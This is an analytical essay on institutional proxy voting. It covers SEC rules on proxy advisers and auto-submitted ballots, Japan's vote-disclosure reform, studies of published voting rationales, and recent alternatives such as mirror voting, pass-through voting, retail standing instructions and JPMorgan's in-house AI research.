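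The parties also disagreed about how much was wrong with the advice. According to the proposal (Federal Register, 2019), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that conflicts of interest were pervasive at both big advisers, and a law firm complained that their disclosures were vague. Some investors who paid for the advice, including New York City's comptroller, were satisfied with how advisers managed and disclosed conflicts. ISS argued that publicly naming its corporate customers would make things worse, because it deliberately kept its researchers from learning who those customers were. The investors' satisfaction deserves some weight, but clients who seldom read the advice can't easily notice a slant in it.

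The final rule of July 2020 was milder. Proxy advisers had to give companies their advice no later than they gave it to clients, but did not have to let companies preview it, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Issues Final Rule Regulating Proxy Voting Advice*. They also had to give clients a way to learn of a company's reply before voting. The SEC did not restrict auto-submission.

Glass Lewis (2020) argued that the SEC had failed to substantiate the charge that advice was full of errors, so it turned its attention to robo-voting midway through, then held back from imposing a "speed bump" on votes. Glass Lewis defended auto-submission as a way to avoid thousands of rote clicks and missed votes, and pointed out that clients could change a vote until the deadline, even after the platform had cast it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the platform takes control away from managers,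 but the concern about robo-voting is that managers don't use the control they have.

Instead of a speed bump, the SEC issued its supplement for managers. It asked them to consider telling clients how much they used auto-submission and what happened when a company replied late. The SEC reasoned that clients might not be able to give informed consent to automatic voting without that information. It also noted that filling in ballots early lets the proxy adviser learn how managers are likely to vote, and asked managers to consider checking whether their contracts let the adviser exploit that knowledge.

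The supplement's instruction about replies applied only when a manager had "become aware" of one. On its own, this would have favoured managers who paid no attention. The rule on proxy advisers was meant to close this gap by ensuring that managers were notified of replies, but proxy advisers did not have to comply until 1 December 2021, as the National Law Review's *Supplemental Guidance Regarding the Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2020) explains.

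### When nobody reads the reply

Shu had warned the SEC in June 2020 that the plan was flawed, because a company's reply can correct an adviser's mistake only if the voter reads it before the vote is final. Shu classified 23 percent of ISS's mutual fund customers as robo-voters and concluded that the rule would be much less effective unless the SEC also disabled automatic voting.

The 23 percent figure is inferred from voting patterns, but the argument does not depend on it. Glass Lewis gave companies up to seven days to submit a response, which it then attached to a reissued report. If the original report came out three weeks before the meeting, clients would have the response two weeks before the meeting. Funds that submit their ballots four days before the meeting could take the response into account, but funds that submit as soon as they receive the advice would have to go back and change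 their votes.

A company's reply doesn't help, even if it arrives in time, when no one opens the ballot. In the records from Glass Lewis's platform, most ballots were submitted automatically even when Glass Lewis opposed management, which is when a company would be most likely to reply. Some staff may have read the papers and let the automatic vote stand, but the group that a reply wouldn't reach could easily be larger than the group Shu identifies as robo-voters.

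Shu's objection is limited, however, because a reply can also work by persuading the adviser. Glass Lewis's analysts reviewed each response and decided whether to change their advice, and a corrected recommendation can reach every client who follows it, including those who read nothing. On this view, the SEC gave up the wrong part of its proposal. Letting companies preview the advice could have corrected some factual errors before the platform filled in any ballots. The final rule relied more on clients reading replies, which robo-voters don't do. Although a preview could have improved the advice, it would not have made anyone check it, and it would have given companies a chance to lobby the adviser in private. Disabling auto-submission would not have guaranteed that anyone checked it either, and it might have had the drawbacks that Hu and colleagues feared.

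### Rescission and the courts

The requirement to notify clients had little time to work. In July 2022, under new leadership, the SEC removed the two conditions that had given companies access to the advice and clients notice of the replies. Investors had told it they feared the conditions would delay the advice and make it less independent. The SEC kept the requirement to disclose conflicts but withdrew the supplement on auto-submission, which contained the specific instruction for managers to consider replies before an automatic vote went in.

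Business groups challenged the reversal, and two appeals courts disagreed about it. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for the National Association of Manufacturers because the SEC had not properly justified the reversal. In September the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. In ISS's own lawsuit, a federal judge in Washington held in February 2024 that advice a client has asked for is not solicitation, and the appeals court there agreed in July 2025. If proxy advice isn't solicitation, advisers don't need an exemption from the solicitation rules, so the SEC can't regulate them by attaching conditions to that exemption.

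The rulings did not change managers' own duties, because those come from a different law, the Investment Advisers Act. The 2019 guidance stayed in effect for the same reason, and the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* added to it in 2026.

### Whether managers looked harder

The available counts give no sign that any of these measures increased scrutiny. Matsusaka and Shu found that robo-voting held roughly steady from 2013 to 2021, a period that includes the 2014 bulletin, the withdrawal of the letters and the 2019 guidance. If many managers had started to review their ballots and act on what they found, robo-voting should have fallen.

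The counts are a weak test, though, because a manager who began reading the advice carefully and agreed with it would still look like a robo-voter. Each measure also applied to all registered managers at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

The Glass Lewis logs would allow a better test because they cover several years on either side of the 2014 bulletin, but Hu and colleagues used them for other questions. Testing the later measures would require logs from after 2017. A researcher would learn most by checking whether the same fund opened more ballots after the change at contested meetings, where the SEC had asked for more analysis.

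Managers' lawyers are resorting to treating close agreement with a proxy adviser as a warning sign. Daly asked whether clients should worry when a manager's votes on non-routine matters are nearly identical to an adviser's standard positions. Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* (2026) therefore suggests that managers with such records consider changing how they use or oversee their adviser. A manager could do this by reading more ballots, or by buying a custom policy, which would make its record look more independent while the platform kept casting the votes.

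## Japan's disclosure of individual votes

While American regulators were telling managers how to review advice, Japan encouraged institutions that invest other people's money to publish how they voted on each item at each company. It added this to its Stewardship Code, a set of principles for these institutions, in May 2017. Votes against directors then rose. This is fairly good evidence that disclosure can change how institutions vote, but not that they consider each vote more carefully, because votes against directors can also be automatic.

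### Comply or explain

Japan introduced the code in 2014. It is not legally binding and works by "comply or explain", according to the legal publication asialaw. An institution that signs up either follows each principle or says publicly why it doesn't. A signatory can therefore keep its individual votes private without breaking the law, but its clients can judge its explanation.

Before the revision, the code called on managers to disclose only their vote totals for each type of proposal. A manager could report, for example, that it had opposed 300 of 6,000 director candidates without revealing which ones. According to *The Tenth Council of Experts* (2016), a paper from the Financial Services Agency, the regulator behind the code, few institutions in some parts of the industry published even these totals.

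Reporting only vote totals also concealed favouritism. Many domestic institutions were banks, trust banks or insurers, and they often supported a company's nominees to stay on good terms with it. Suzuki (2017) describes item-by-item disclosure as a remedy for such conflicts of interest in *How the Stewardship Code Revision Is Changing Japan's Shareholder Meetings*, a Japanese report for the Daiwa Institute of Research. Such disclosure would reveal, for example, if a bank-owned manager backed a failing chairman at one of the bank's borrowers.

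### Where opposition rose

Uchida and Yoshikawa (2025), in *The Differential Effect of Regulatory Signals on Shareholder Dissent*, studied 7,887 votes on 5,051 directors at 495 of Japan's 500 largest listed companies. The revision took effect across the whole market at once, so there was no unaffected group. They instead compared companies by who owned their shares. Domestic institutions depend on Japanese regulators for their standing much more than foreign ones do, so if the revision increased opposition, the increase should be largest where domestic institutions held the most shares.

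Waseda University's *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability* (2025) reports a significant increase in votes against directors, especially at companies with high domestic institutional ownership, and little or no change where foreign institutions held more. The announcement does not say how large the increase was. *The Effects of Revised Disclosure Rules for Voting at Shareholder Meetings* (2025), the university's Japanese summary of the same study, reports that the effect was strongest where a company's results had worsened or a candidate's independence was in doubt.

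The comparison is indirect, because it relates opposition at a company to who held its shares, not to how each holder voted. Part of the later rise could also be an earlier trend continuing. *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting* found that several groups had already become more likely to oppose top managers at less profitable companies after the original code of 2014. They included insurers, foreign investors, and trust banks that had accepted the code and did not lend to the company. A general trend wouldn't easily explain why it mattered so much in 2017 whether owners were domestic or foreign, though foreign investors may have finished adjusting earlier.

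Katsuya Kikuchi of Tokio Marine Asset Management said the revision had raised commitment because "every manager is held accountable for each voting decision" (*No longer silent, Japan asset managers flex muscle in legacy to Abe*, 2022). A manager would say this whether or not it was true, but the explanation is plausible.

### More opposition without more reading

Researchers often treat votes against management as a sign of scrutiny because they assume that an inattentive investor votes with management or doesn't vote. That assumption was reasonable for Japan's domestic institutions before 2017, but it fails for pre-filled ballots, because investors can vote against management without reading the ballot.

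Stricter written guidelines can also raise opposition without anyone reading a company's papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager holds 1,000 companies and opposes the chief executive wherever return on equity has stayed below 5 percent for three years, a condition that 100 of them meet. If it raises the threshold to 8 percent and 250 companies now meet the condition, it opposes two and a half times as many chief executives. Weak results and a lack of independence triggered the most opposition in the Japanese study, and a written rule can cover both.

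Managers may also have followed proxy advisers more closely. *Key Issues for the 2017 Shareholder Meetings* (Suzuki, 2017), published that April, predicted that managers might turn to advisers to deal with their conflicts of interest. By the autumn, Suzuki had concluded that disclosure probably increased both opposition and the advisers' influence. The SEC's 2004 letters had given American managers with conflicts of interest a similar reason to follow advisers' recommendations.

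These explanations predict different voting patterns:

| Why opposition rose | What the votes should show |
|---|---|
| Stricter guidelines | New opposition at nearly every company that misses a changed threshold, starting in the season it changed |
| Closer following of an adviser | New opposition mainly to candidates the adviser opposes, shifting when the adviser changes its policy |
| More reading | More exceptions to both guidelines and advice, in both directions, for reasons particular to the company |

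A proper test would compare each manager's votes with its guidelines and its adviser's recommendations, before and after the revision. Platform logs would also help.

Tsukioka examined the first individual votes published, from June 2017, and found large differences between types of institution. Trust banks and bank-owned fund managers, for example, tended to oppose directors at poorly performing companies. These differences make it unlikely that all the institutions were copying one adviser, but they could result from different guidelines.

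More recent figures also suggest that investors don't simply copy the advisers' recommendations. Computershare's *2024 Japanese AGM Season Review* (2024) reports that ISS recommended votes against 66 percent more board resolutions than in 2023. Yet the share of director elections with at least 10 percent opposition fell by 2.1 percentage points, to 11.5 percent. If most investors had followed ISS automatically, that share should have risen. Resolutions that the advisers opposed still received less support, so the advisers hadn't lost their influence.

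The most persuasive sign that an asset manager used judgement is a vote that no simple rule would produce. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Nikko Asset Management and Asset Management One had voted for a foreign investor's board nominees against the wishes of a Japanese company's management. An asset manager has to compare the candidates to vote well in such a contest, although it could still follow an adviser's recommendation without doing so.

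Evidence from other countries is at least as consistent with investors following advisers more closely as with investors reading more. *Every Vote Counts* (Li and Yoon, 2023), a preliminary draft, studied ten jurisdictions that made vote disclosure compulsory between 2013 and 2021. The chance that a management proposal failed doubled, rising by half a percentage point. The chance that opposition reached at least half the level needed to defeat a proposal rose by one percentage point from about 2.8 percent. Both effects were stronger where ISS opposed the proposal. Li and Yoon infer that the extra opposition reflected at least some easily obtained information about quality, but it could equally mean that more investors followed ISS's advice.

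### Do published reasons show knowledge of the company?

The reason given for a vote could in principle show whether the voter had read anything. In *Voting Rationales*, Michaely, Rubio and Yi (2024) collected 394,524 reasons that 251 institutions gave for opposing directors at US companies between 2014 and 2022. Only 71,998 were distinct, so institutions used each wording about five and a half times on average. The researchers sorted 1,438 of them by hand and trained a language model to sort the rest into 12 topics.

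Lack of independence made up 21 percent of the topics investors mentioned, and lack of board diversity made up 18 percent. Long tenure and too many board seats were also common. Among the reasons sorted by hand, only five cited a poor share price and only three cited a director's lack of skills or experience. Investors mostly cited things they could count from a database, and seldom cited how well the director did the job.

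The reasons were accurate, though. When the share of women on a board was 10 percentage points higher, the share of investors' reasons that cited diversity was 7.5 points lower. Investors who often complained of too few women also opposed more directors at companies with few women. Michaely and colleagues conclude that the reasons are sincere and that investors use more independent judgement than earlier research suggested. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is weaker because the same pattern would appear if the platform applied a custom policy, opposing every director with too many board seats and attaching a standard sentence saying so.

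They also argue that investors tailor their reasons to each company. As evidence, they report that reasons the same investor gave at different companies had an average similarity score of about 0.45, on a scale from 0 (no shared topics) to 1 (identical topics). But the score compares only which of the 12 topics the reasons mention, not their wording. An investor that used one stock sentence about diversity at half of its companies and another about board seats at the rest would score about 0.5, because two of its reasons would match perfectly half the time and otherwise share no topics.

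Robo-voters (again with a 99 percent cutoff) that followed the same adviser gave very similar reasons for their votes at the same meeting. The similarity score was 0.96 for ISS followers and 0.99 for Glass Lewis followers, compared with 0.44 for investors in general. The robo-voters were evidently passing on their adviser's reasons, so investors can publish a reason without forming one themselves.

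Other investors' reasons differed from the robo-voters' at the same meetings, with an average similarity of 0.53. Michaely and colleagues treat this as evidence that most institutions don't echo their advisers. But 0.53 is no lower than the similarity among investors in general, and custom policies could account for much of the difference. They cite better evidence of discretion from other researchers, who found that fund families oppose only about 14 percent of the directors who breach the families' own criteria. These many exceptions could come from people's decisions or from some further rule.

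The reasons given for individual votes vary in quality. *Transparency in Voting* (Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues, 2026) lists BlackRock's reasons for its votes on eight similar proposals about majority voting in 2023. BlackRock supported three and opposed five. One reason for opposition was that the company "already has policies in place to address these issues", which someone would have had to confirm by checking the company's policies. Another was that the proposal was not in shareholders' best interests, a reason that could be given for opposing any proposal at any company.

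Institutions also give reasons least often for the votes they are most likely to have approved without reading. Over the ten years to June 2023, they explained 17 percent of votes against management at annual meetings, but only 2 percent of votes in its favour. Investors that almost always followed ISS or management were about a third less likely than average to publish any reasons. Michaely and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the reasons for supporting directors were empty statements, such as that a vote for the candidate "is warranted".

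The best evidence that investors think about individual votes comes from votes that break their own patterns. Macciocchi and colleagues trained a separate model on each investor's record in uncontested director elections. The models predicted 98 percent of votes correctly, although always guessing "for" would be right about 90 percent of the time. When a model predicted opposition but the investor supported the director, the investor was nearly twice as likely to publish a reason, from a base of about 7 percent. One investor explained that a director exceeded its limit on board seats by only one and that it had no other concerns. It had apparently considered its rule and decided not to apply it. Most of these unexpected votes still had no published explanation.

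Published reasons can be useful even when a rule generates them. Boards were more likely to add women, or to reduce long tenures and outside commitments, when heavy opposition came with reasons that named the relevant problem. Heavy opposition alone was usually not linked to these changes. The link may not be causal, but a board can act on a standard sentence about tenure whether or not the investor who sent it read the company's papers.

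### What publicity reaches

US mutual funds have had to publish their votes since 2003, yet about a third of fund families were still robo-voting in 2021. Li and Yoon cite an earlier study by Cremers and Romano, which looked at votes on share-based pay around the time the rule took effect and found no increase in scrutiny.

The contrast with Japan is most likely because disclosure mainly puts pressure on votes that are hard to defend. A Japanese asset manager that always backed its business partners looked bad once its votes were public. An American fund that follows ISS can publish every vote and still appear independent of management, so disclosure gives it little reason to change.

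Disclosure can also encourage institutions to act for show. Uchida and Yoshikawa attribute the Japanese result to domestic institutions' need for regulators' approval, which gives them a reason to oppose more directors but not necessarily to study them. *Stewardship Theater* (2022) argues that large American managers likewise use their votes to reduce political pressure. In a survey of 22 respondents by Macciocchi and colleagues, many said that publishing reasons was a way to demonstrate independence from proxy advisers, which is a motive to write reasons that look independent. At a 2019 meeting on Japan's code, the Financial Services Agency (2019) acknowledged a related complaint, that institutions were talking to companies more often but the quality of those talks still had room to improve.

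Disclosure would address unread ballots more directly if managers also published how each ballot was submitted. Clients could then see whether the platform had submitted a ballot automatically at a contested meeting, and whether anyone had changed a pre-filled vote. Managers could still click through ballots without reading them, so clients would also need a stricter check. A client could pick a few votes at random, including votes in favour, and ask the manager what in the company's own papers had supported each one.

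## Since 2025: not voting, copied votes, standing instructions and in-house AI

Disclosure rules and the SEC's guidance kept managers responsible for the approval and tried to make them take it more seriously. Since 2025, American policy has moved toward letting managers give up that responsibility. They may stop voting, copy other shareholders' votes or let savers choose, and companies may now collect standing instructions from individual shareholders to vote with the board. A few managers have instead kept the vote and replaced the outside adviser, in JPMorgan's case partly with AI. The arrangements differ in who decides and when, and the timing matters because nobody can review a proposal before the company publishes it.

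### The campaign against proxy advisers

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on proxy advisers, on the grounds that the top firms often "advance and prioritize radical politically-motivated agendas", as Virginia Business reports. The order told the SEC to consider making proxy advisers register under the law that governs asset managers and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. It also told federal agencies to investigate possible antitrust violations, according to Fenwick's *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026).

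US law requires investors who act together and hold more than 5 percent of a company to disclose themselves as a group. The order asked the SEC to consider when managers who use the same adviser form such a group, and Daly warned that a manager who habitually follows an adviser could be treated as part of one. That would create a legal risk in agreeing with an adviser, which the SEC's staff had made legally comfortable in 2004. A manager could lower the risk by reading its ballots, but also by not voting.

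Texas passed its own law in 2025, requiring advisers to disclose conspicuously when their advice isn't based solely on shareholders' financial interests. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge barred Texas from enforcing it against them while the case continued. Glass Lewis then announced plans to stop issuing benchmark recommendations starting in 2027, which will make clients decide more of their votes before the voting season starts.

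Critics and defenders disagree about what the campaign is for. Daly describes an "oligopoly" that imposes its social and political views on companies without owning their shares. The advisers have long answered that clients set the policies and decide the votes. Two of the loudest critics, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon and Tesla's Elon Musk, run companies whose directors and pay plans the advisers judge. Shareholder activists see some of the new arrangements as a way to weaken them, and other changes give them reason to be suspicious. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped reviewing the substance of most company requests to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, and submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to 789 in 2026.

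The complaint about unread ballots is valid whatever the motive. But a reformer who mainly wanted careful voting would presumably object just as much to automatic votes for management, which the recent measures make easier to cast.

### Not voting, abstaining and copying

At the start of December 2026, the SEC supplemented its 2019 guidance. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule" and that it was time to break with it (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). The SEC now says explicitly that a manager may agree with a client that follows an index or a formula not to vote, even on mergers. They may also agree that the manager will only vote "abstain" or will vote only on certain matters.

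The client has to give informed consent. For a mutual fund, though, the client is the fund itself, and its board sets the scope of the manager's authority, so a saver with money in an index fund may never be asked to consent.

A fund that never opened its ballots is at least being honest when it stops voting. It no longer pays for advice or casts votes that don't reflect its own judgement. The shareholders who still vote then make the decision.

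A shareholder meeting can do business only if a minimum share of the company's stock, called a quorum, is represented. *Mirror Voting*, a September 2026 working paper by Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy that the SEC cites, estimates that about 3 percent of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds stayed away. Abstentions count toward the quorum, which is why the SEC mentions them as an option.

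In mirror voting, the manager splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes, so nobody at the fund has to form a view. This also secures the quorum. The choice between these methods can decide the result, because some proposals need a majority of the votes cast, others a majority of the shares present, and mergers often a majority of all shares.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Index funds hold 25, and the owners of another 15 never vote. The remaining 60 split 42 for and 18 against. The table shows the "for" votes as a percentage of each total.

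| Total that the rule uses | Index funds don't vote | Index funds abstain | Index funds mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Shares present | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| All shares | 42% | 42% | 59.5% |

Abstaining would defeat a proposal that 70 percent of active voters support if the rule counts shares present. Mirroring other shareholders' votes would pass a merger that would fail if the index funds didn't vote. None of the three methods is neutral under every rule, so a manager who uses one of them at every meeting to stay neutral still affects some results without having looked at them.

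Mirroring also gives more weight to whoever else votes. If the holders of 15 of the 60 active shares follow ISS without reading the proposals, they have 18 percent of the vote when the index funds vote on their own views (15 of 85), but in effect 25 percent when the index funds copy the rest (15 of 60). The same goes for holders who back management by habit. Mirror voting therefore works well only if the other shareholders read what they are voting on, and otherwise makes things worse.

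The permission also fits the problem poorly. The fund families that robo-vote are mostly small, while some of the largest index managers employ people to study contested votes. If those managers stop voting, fewer shares will be voted by people who have studied the issue.

A hybrid arrangement, in which the manager votes only on matters such as mergers and contested board elections, looks better. The hypothetical team of four with 1,680 hours would have more than three hours for each of its 500 hard items if it could drop the other 19,500. The drawback is that the manager would overlook a bad director in an uncontested election. Even so, this is the only option in the guidance that could plausibly lead to more review of any item.

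### Letting fund investors choose

Under pass-through voting, a fund's investors state their preferences or pick a voting policy from a list, and the fund votes its shares in proportion to their choices. Almazora, citing Broadridge figures, reports that more than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 the year before.

By the end of July 2026, 507,000 Vanguard investors with $151.3 billion had chosen a voting policy, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Vanguard (2026) puts the programme's assets at about $4 trillion, so these investors hold a little under 4 percent of the total. Weighted by assets, 38 percent of the choices were for siding with company boards, 28 percent for the funds' own policy and 1 percent for mirror voting.

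Savers therefore make their decision when they pick a policy, before most of the companies concerned have published their ballots. Someone who picks the board-aligned policy has approved pay plans that don't exist yet. The institutions that used Glass Lewis's ready-made policies did much the same, and hardly ever voted by hand afterwards. Pass-through voting may represent savers' values better than a manager's guess would, which is a gain on questions where values differ, but it doesn't increase the number of people who read the proposal.

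It could even reduce the reading. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) models a fund whose manager learns something about whether a proposal is good. Each investor either delegates to the manager or votes directly, and picking a policy counts as voting directly. The proposal's value to an investor has a part common to everybody, such as the effect on profits, and a personal part, such as a view on climate policy.

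If investors want the same thing and information is free, the best system is to let them choose whether to vote or delegate. Those who know little delegate, and the votes come from those who know something useful, perhaps a pension fund with local knowledge. Forcing everyone to vote would be worse because it would add uninformed votes.

The result changes when investors disagree. An investor with strong views and no information will keep the vote, because expressing those views matters more to that investor than using the manager's knowledge. But voting without that knowledge also hurts everyone else in the fund, and the investor has no reason to take that harm into account. Too few votes may then be informed, and investors as a group can be better off if the manager votes all the shares.

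The effect of polarisation depends on which investors become more polarised. If moderates also develop strong views, many of them stop delegating and the manager's information goes unused. If only investors at the extremes become more polarised, moderates keep delegating, and letting investors choose whether to delegate can work better than full delegation. Even then, the manager can have too much influence, because the large block it votes may override a bigger group of investors who disagree.

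Research costs make the problem worse, even among investors who agree on everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that studying a merger costs a manager $50,000 and is worth $1,000 for every million shares the manager votes. With 60 million shares, the research is worth $60,000, so the manager does it. If investors holding a fifth of those shares take back their votes, the manager is left with 48 million shares, the research is worth only $48,000, and the manager stops doing it. The investors who still delegate now rely on a manager who knows no more than they do, so they have less reason to stay. A fifth is realistic, since by the third quarter of 2025 investors with more than 20 percent of eligible assets at BlackRock, over $800 billion, had opted to vote directly.

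A manager may offer choice anyway, because investors who can vote their own way are less likely to take their money elsewhere. In the model, breaking up a big fund's block also makes close votes more likely and gives smaller funds more reason to do research. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on who the other shareholders are. A company with several hedge funds among its owners might benefit overall, while one owned mostly by small robo-voting funds probably wouldn't.

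### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Individual investors vote only about 30 percent of the shares they own directly, while institutions vote roughly 77 percent of theirs, according to figures cited in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). In September 2025 the SEC's staff let Exxon Mobil try to raise the individual share by allowing these investors to give the company a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting.

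Shareholders in Exxon Mobil's retail voting program can apply their standing instruction to all matters or exclude contested director elections and mergers, according to Sidley's *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* (2025). They have to opt in, they get a reminder every year, and they can leave the program. They can also override the instruction for a particular meeting, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025).

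The staff approved a similar plan for Goldman Sachs on 28 September 2026. The next day it approved Tesla's and said any company could run a programme the same way. Under Tesla's plan, shareholders can enrol at any time and might one day sign up for several companies' programmes at once. Companies made little use of such programmes in the 2026 season, so there are no results to judge yet.

A standing instruction works like a pre-filled ballot that is submitted automatically, except that the board fills in the ballot on its own proposals. A fund that robo-votes with ISS at least relies on someone outside the company. Under a standing instruction, the shareholder decides once to trust the board, and that decision counts as support for everything the board later proposes.

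In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at Goldman went against retention bonuses worth $80 million for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. So out of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against and 25 were not voted. If 10 of the 25 unvoted shares had been enrolled, the result would have been 60 for and 25 against. Opposition would have fallen from 33 percent to 29, even if no shareholder found the bonuses any more reasonable. That change is small, but it would bring opposition below 30 percent, the level at which companies usually respond.

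Supporters reply that the programmes bring in shareholders who would otherwise not vote, and who tend to side with management when they do. That is partly fair, and shareholders who enrol risk only their own money. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, called the design "blatantly one-sided" and wanted investors to be able to set instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on pay. On 8 October the SEC's staff said that companies needn't offer any alternative, but that a programme may, subject to some conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. A proxy adviser could therefore gain a new group of automatic followers if a company offered the adviser's recommendations as an option.

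The option to exclude mergers and contested elections is the best feature, because it lets shareholders make the decisions most worth reviewing themselves. It would do more good as the default, since shareholders who enrol to avoid thinking about ballots are unlikely to choose it.

### What JPMorgan replaced

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm was reported to be replacing proxy advisers with an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, for its US votes. JPMorgan believes it is the first large investment firm to drop them, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the platform would do. The pensions magazine IPE reported that it would replace the advisers' recommendations as well as their data and research, while Fenwick wrote that it would manage all aspects of the voting process.

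JPMorgan's own description is narrower and doesn't describe the AI as recommending votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management writes in its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) that it began developing in-house research that uses AI to assess filings, collect data and summarise research for more than 3,000 US annual meetings. Since 1 April 2026 it has not used any outside adviser's research or data in the United States, except where it must delegate, such as when it has a conflict of interest.

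A summary leaves the reader to decide how to vote, although it can mislead by leaving something out. Pre-filling the ballot with a recommended vote would return staff to the position they were in with ISS.

JPMorgan made an earlier change that may prove more important than the AI. Starting with the 2025 season, its staff no longer saw outside advisers' recommendations, so they couldn't simply accept them. They could still apply the firm's own rulebook without thinking.

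J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) assign the approval of votes to a proxy administrator, who works with the stewardship team and portfolio managers. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, while others, such as those on executive pay or mergers, call for a case-by-case decision. For those, the administrator decides whether to send the item to portfolio managers or vote based on the firm's experience with similar proposals. The description of this process doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't explain what anyone must do to check a summary before relying on it.

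The guidelines do use the word "override", but for a vote that departs from JPMorgan's own fixed rules. The administrator has to review the reasons for each override, refer it to a committee if necessary and keep records, which may include a statement that the vote was free of conflicts. These are sensible precautions against favouritism, but they also make departing from a rule more work than applying it. The guidelines treat voting by the fixed rules as a way of managing conflicts, much as the SEC's 2004 letters treated following an adviser.

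Outside firms still administer the voting instructions for every company. They may also decide how to vote when only certain index-tracking portfolios hold a company's shares, and they vote all the shares in one group of index strategies.

JPMorgan's account of the AI research doesn't include an override rate, meaning how often staff reject or correct what the system produces. The voting figures can't be used as a substitute. In 2025 the firm voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings and opposed management on 10.5 percent of the proposals, but its written rules could have produced much of that opposition. Its portfolios split their votes on 2,198 proposals, about 2 percent. These splits are a somewhat better sign of judgement, since a team that votes differently from the others must give its reasons in writing, though some splits may come from shares that an outside firm voted. All these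 figures also date from before the firm stopped using outside research.

There is good evidence that people at JPMorgan study some hard cases. When an activist proposed four directors at the oil refiner Phillips 66, JPMorgan met both sides and backed two of the four candidates, a vote no simple rule would have produced. It wanted more refining experience on the board but did not endorse the activist's plan to split the company. Before the vote on Tesla's plan to pay Musk up to $1 trillion, JPMorgan staff met the company four times, then voted in favour despite doubts about the cost to other shareholders.

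The ordinary items are harder to judge. The stewardship team has 31 people. If all of them did nothing but vote for 60 seven-hour days, they would have just under eight minutes a proposal, or about an hour and a quarter a meeting. In practice they also talk to companies, which leaves less time for voting, but portfolio managers share the work and some meetings fall outside the main season. A good AI summary could help the team consider much more in the time it has. It could also lead the firm to decide that the team needs less time. Rob Hardy, who used to run stewardship at JPMorgan's asset management arm, said in a blog post that AI could help with the "boring and routine stuff" but might become an excuse to cut stewardship teams. He also pointed out that managers first turned to proxy advisers because of cost.

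Wells Fargo's wealth management division made a move similar to JPMorgan's early in 2026, leaving ISS for an internal voting system. Tumelo, a voting technology firm, launched an AI research platform for managers. Its co-founder, Will Goodwin, complains that advisers' research can arrive only days before a meeting. Software that analyzes a filing on the day it comes out would fix that and give staff time to look into its findings.

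### Checking what an AI proposes

In the January 2026 speech to New York lawyers, Daly made the official case for AI voting agents. Daly imagined an agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, assesses them against the manager's stated values and produces "principled voting recommendations" almost for free. People would have to review the output, and managers would have to be able to audit it. Daly said that AI, if done right, would enhance human judgement rather than replace it.

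This case is strongest on the quality of the advice. Proxy advisers apply general rules to save money, whereas an AI agent can read every company's full filing at very little cost. It can also apply a manager's own policy without the manager paying for a tailored service.

Separate agents might also make different mistakes. Take the earlier example of five voters who all follow an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time. If each voter instead had its own agent, equally accurate but with independent errors, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time, without any human review. Most of that gain would disappear if the managers bought the same product, or if their agents ran on the same underlying model and misread filings in the same way.

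The review is the weak part, because producing recommendations with AI doesn't reduce the time needed to check them. At five minutes each, checking JPMorgan's 100,672 proposals would take about 8,400 hours whether the advice came from ISS or from software. Daly's remark about the effort of overriding a default applies equally to defaults set by AI. A manager that adopted AI because it had no time for ballots won't have time to audit the AI's answers either, unless the software reliably identifies the few that need examining.

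Iwasaki (2025), in *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence*, worries about the same step inside the advisory firms. When the European Union's markets regulator asked advisers about AI in 2022, some were using it to gather and process information, but said it did not "directly or autonomously" generate voting advice. Nobody outside the firms could verify this. Iwasaki expects AI to take on more of the work. Once software has extracted the facts, sorted them and scored the company, an analyst naturally starts from its output, and the human part could shrink to "mere confirmation". Investors might then take the advice for neutral fact and follow it more mechanically.

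Iwasaki's argument is about what could happen and includes no measurements of analysts at work. The fear that AI will treat different companies the same way is less persuasive, because the evidence comes from ratings of companies' environmental and social records that seem to have relied mostly on fixed scoring rules. A language model that reads the full filing should do better. The point about hidden bias is stronger. An adviser that also sells consulting to companies might train its model on documents that present those clients as examples of good governance. The model could learn to favour them even if the consultants and the analysts never speak to each other.

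Iwasaki also asks who would be responsible. If several people handle a recommendation and nobody records what each checked, the firm can truthfully say that people reviewed it but be unable to prove it. Iwasaki's proposed remedies include assigning responsibility clearly and protecting whistleblowers, since outsiders could hardly detect a slanted model without help from someone who built it.

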